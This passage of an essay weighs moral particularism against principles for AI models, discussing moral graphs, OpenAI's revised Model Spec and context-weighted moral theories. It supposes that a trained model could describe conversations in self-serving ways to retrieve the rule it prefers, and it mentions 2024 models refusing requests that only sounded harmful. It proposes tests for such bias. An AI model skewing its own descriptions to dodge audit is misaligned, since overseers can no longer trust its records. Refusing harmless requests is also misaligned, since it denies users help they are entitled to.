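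A guide can also make an indefinite standard specific enough to apply. Onora O'Neill's example is that teachers must set work appropriate to their students' abilities, which leaves open how difficult is too difficult. "Treat people with care" is equally indefinite when the woman with the worrying test result asks a chatbot what to do. The distress edge makes it more specific by putting comfort before facts.

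The particularist David McNaughton called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". The practical arguments for and against principles are about people, and some change when applied to a system that talks with millions of users.

### Predictability

Hooker argues that people benefit greatly from cooperating, that cooperation requires them to predict one another, and that shared principles help them do so. Dancy replies that people "are quite capable of judging how to behave case by case" and that others can still predict what they will do. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible that someone who judges every case afresh is less predictable than someone who has internalised rules.

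OpenAI makes a similar argument for its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that specific policies reduce variation across similar prompts. Suppose two women in the same condition word their messages slightly differently. If a chatbot judges each message afresh and puts comfort first 80% of the time, the chance that it treats them alike is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If it instead follows the distress edge and recognises the context 95% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%.

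Much of this advantage depends on the rule being crude. Generalists often defend principles by adding conditions, such as "comfort first, unless she can take in the numbers". The chatbot then has to judge whether she can. If it gives the same answer only 80% of the time, it again treats the two women alike only 68% of the time. Generalists therefore need to show that conditional principles combined with judgment are more predictable than judgment alone.

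A predictable system can still make consistent mistakes. For example, it may comfort a distressed nurse who fully understands her results. But if she knows that it tends to comfort people in distress, she can ask for the figures instead.

### Special pleading

People often interpret their duties in their own favour without noticing. McKeever and Ridge argue that principles help because people can adopt them before their interests are at stake. Stating a principle publicly also helps, because each convenient exception can then symbolize a lack of commitment. The psychologist George Ainslie gathered evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking, even though one more cigarette would do almost no harm.

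Dancy thinks that the cure for poor judgment is better judgment. He says people should "look again, as hard as one can" at the reasons and ask themselves whether they are really so different from everyone else. He admits that this can fail, but says that an appeal to principle can fail too. Generalists doubt that looking again does much good, given human nature.

Training can give a model something like an interest of its own. If users reward comforting answers, the model may learn to favor them. When it writes its own description of the context, it might then describe a calm woman with an urgent question as distressed, and the system would retrieve Comfort First. Anyone reading the record would see the model following an edge people had voted for. Fixing the edge in advance, as McKeever and Ridge recommend, doesn't prevent this, because the model still writes the description that determines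 which edge is retrieved.

Researchers could test whether a model describes conversations in ways that favour the answers it prefers. One copy of the model would describe conversations without seeing the graph, and another would describe them after learning which card each description would retrieve. If the second copy's descriptions retrieve cards that suit its preferred answers more often than the first copy's do, the model is doing something like special pleading. The builders could then use only descriptions from copies that haven't seen the graph. They could also follow Dancy's advice and have another copy look again at the conversation, although copies with the same training may share the same bias.

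The user can check the description too. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the latest Model Spec, in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. A chatbot could likewise tell the woman that she seems frightened and ask whether she would rather start with the figures.

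### Accountability

Stephen Darwall argues that people can hold one another accountable only if they have principles they can state publicly, and that this accountability is part of respecting one another. Particularists reply that people can hold one another accountable by discussing the reasons in the case and what cancelled or strengthened them.

Suppose the woman later asks the company why its chatbot held back the odds. The company could cite the distress edge and the vote behind it, which in the case study would typically have involved about 15 people. Or it could say that she seemed too panicked to take in a number. The second answer is more useful to her because she can dispute it. The company can't get that answer from the edge, so the particularists seem to be right in this case.

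A principle helps more if a patient complains that another patient in the same condition was told the odds. She normally has access only to her own conversation, so she can't compare the two cases reason by reason. If the principle is published, she can object without seeing anyone else's conversation. OpenAI gives a related reason for publishing the Model Spec, saying that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

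### Rigidity and the record of expert judgment

McNaughton calls inflexibility a "serious vice" and partly blames it on reliance on principles. Dancy describes a person who can't make the decision the facts obviously call for, because it seems inconsistent with an earlier one. Particularists worry that principles distort judgment itself by encouraging people to force a complicated case into a familiar category, so generalists can't answer them just by saying that applying a principle takes judgment.

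Klingefjord and colleagues similarly thought the language models of 2024 relied too much on vague principles. The models promoted diversity where it was inappropriate and refused requests that only sounded harmful. Tying each value to a context should make a model less likely to give one value too much weight everywhere. But the model can still give it too much weight within that context, and a system that always picks the nearest recorded context will put some cases in the wrong one.

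In 2015, the philosopher Jennifer Zamzow proposed assessing the particularists' worry by looking at research from other fields that compares rules with expert judgment. One example is a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which compares clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, much of this research suggests that rules do better.

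Experts do not always beat simple rules in complicated cases, but this finding is harder to apply to a moral graph. No later event settles whether comfort should have come first, in the way that an outcome shows whether a prediction was right. Somebody also has to judge whether the distress edge applies, while a formula may use inputs that need little judgment, such as a patient's age. The research therefore supports rules most strongly where a system can detect their conditions reliably. Researchers could make a closer comparison by showing people replies produced by following an edge and replies produced by the model's own judgment, without saying which is which, and asking which are wiser.

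### What an auditor can check

A model could use a moral graph in at least three ways. It could follow the edge it retrieves. It could follow a principle that someone has distilled from many edges, such as "Comfort people until they can take in the facts their decision depends on, then tell them those facts." Or it could read the edges as examples and judge for itself.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that models will cite the graph when they give reasons, much as courts cite case law. The table compares how much an auditor could check under each policy.

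| What the auditor asks | Follow the retrieved edge | Follow a distilled principle | Judge with edges as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the guidance come from? | Votes on that comparison | Votes on the edges, but none on the principle | Votes on the examples, but their influence is unclear |
| Did it apply here? | Compare the context with the conversation | Check the principle's condition, such as whether she could take in facts | There is no stated condition to check |
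| Did the reply follow it? | Compare the reply with the card | Compare the reply with the principle | Test the model on many similar cases |
| How can the builders correct it? | Change the edge or add a narrower one | Reword the principle and recheck it against the edges | Change the examples and test again |

The retrieved edge is the easiest to trace, but it can be traced only to a vote with no recorded reason. A distilled principle can include a reason, and an auditor can count how many edges agree with it. But several principles may fit the same edges equally well, so whoever writes the principle gains influence that no participant approved. Asking participants to vote on the principle as well would help.

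If a principle drawn from the graph agrees with 90 of 100 edges, the other ten could be voters' mistakes or real exceptions. Hooker questions whether particular judgements have priority over general principles as a source of moral knowledge, and his doubt seems reasonable here. An edge that passed by eight votes to seven is weak evidence against a principle that fits 90 others, but an edge with nearly unanimous support may well be a real exception.

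When a model judges from examples, an auditor can remove one and see whether the reply changes. A change would show that the example had an influence, but not what the model learned from it. The model could explain its judgement, but the explanation might not match what produced the reply. Judging from examples may still give the best replies in unusual cases, since a reply that is easy to trace can still be wrong.

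### Where the graph gives no ranking

None of these policies determines what to do where the graph has no edge. Klingefjord and colleagues would "allow for model discretion" in the conflicts they leave out, and they suggest personalised models or a vote for cycles.

Discretion has different effects when one model advises millions of people than when many human advisers do. Suppose 60% of people would put comfort first in a disputed context and 40% would put the facts first. Human advisers would probably divide similarly, but a single model might put comfort first in every conversation. The model could reproduce the division by choosing at random in the same proportions, but it would then treat similar people differently for no reason.

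Personalised models work better when a choice mainly affects the user. They are less suited to cycles when one side gains what the other loses. If a tenant and a landlord each have a model that favours them, they still disagree about the rent. A vote would produce a decision, but a majority can outvote the people with most at stake. Klingefjord and colleagues also criticise voting for not using expert knowledge.

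The right response depends on why an edge is missing. If nobody voted on a pair of values, a model might reasonably extrapolate from similar edges. If people voted and disagreed, it should be more cautious, for example by telling the user that people disagree. The builders could help the model distinguish these cases by keeping disputed pairs in the graph and marking them.

### Asking the user

A system can also help the user weigh considerations in a particular case. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, suggest this as future work, using the example of Sally, who is planning a holiday with an AI assistant called PAL. Sally asks about the carbon footprints of two trips and leans towards Malaga. PAL reminds her that she has previously preferred good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally answers that sustainability matters more this time because the weather will be good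 and she will spend little time in the hotel. PAL records what it has learned for later use.

In this short conversation, the person affected by the ranking gives a reason for it, which a moral graph lacks. PAL can tell from that reason that the ranking might change on a rainy holiday. A chatbot could similarly ask the woman whether she wants the odds now and what would help her decide.

A person who is panicking may be unable to weigh anything, and an assistant can steer her decision by choosing what to remind her of. Her preferences also shouldn't settle a question that mainly affects someone else. A moral graph adds the judgement of people outside the conversation, which may help in these cases.

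Most of *Accounting for Context* is about a system that adjusts the weights of moral theories by itself. In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It starts with a weight of 0.6 on utilitarianism, which favours saving the insulin, and 0.4 on a rule-based theory, which favours saving the patient. When the robot has little time or computing power, it can't reliably forecast how many people will need the insulin, so it multiplies the weight of utilitarianism for the left room by 0.1. This leaves 0.06 against 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

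Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their adjustment methods can produce any set of positive weights, given the right choice of these context numbers. The adjusted weights can make the robot choose an option that every theory it consults ranks lower. In one example, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, so both rank the left room higher. The theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, which gives it a total of 2.2, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right room, which gives it 2.61, so the robot goes right.

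Szabo and Modgil consider this result acceptable because the theories' scores aren't equally reliable for both rooms. The result also shows why an auditor should examine the context numbers as closely as the original weights. A robot that set its own numbers could justify going to whichever room it already favoured, just as a model could write a context description to justify a choice it already favoured.

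### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI's revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 is a current example of relying on judgment within fixed boundaries. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand what people intend and value, so that they can judge well when instructions don't cover a situation, and that they must stay under human oversight. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

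OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae reports that it did so because the form of a reply should suit the individual user's language, culture and preferences. Some firmer defaults remain, including one that guards against a form of special pleading. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

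The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged and the order of authority among instructions was fundamentally the same. He describes the five values as "deontological principles and rules of action", in contrast to the emphasis on character in the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. The revision therefore gives models more room for judgment while keeping principles. In March, OpenAI had argued that a model told only to "be helpful and safe" would have to make contested decisions that people should be able to debate. Retiring style rules is consistent with that argument, since tastes in style differ and mistakes about style usually do little harm.

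In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what they really want undermines their agency. Mowshowitz discusses a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should check first and place the order if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. The user made the rule because they did not trust their later judgment, and Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than the Spec allows.

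The five values don't settle whether comfort or facts should come first for the woman. Care may be a reason to comfort her first, while honesty and agency may be reasons to tell her the odds, so the distress edge gives more specific guidance. But under the Spec, she can usually settle the matter by asking for the odds. A moral graph has no rule for when a user's request overrides the participants' ranking.

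OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, so it is too early to judge how well the approach works. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In March, OpenAI had said it preferred examples near an important decision boundary. Builders who give a model edges from a moral graph as examples face the same problem. A calm person with a deadline and a frightened person with plenty of time are both easy cases, and neither teaches the model much about someone who is frightened and has to decide today.
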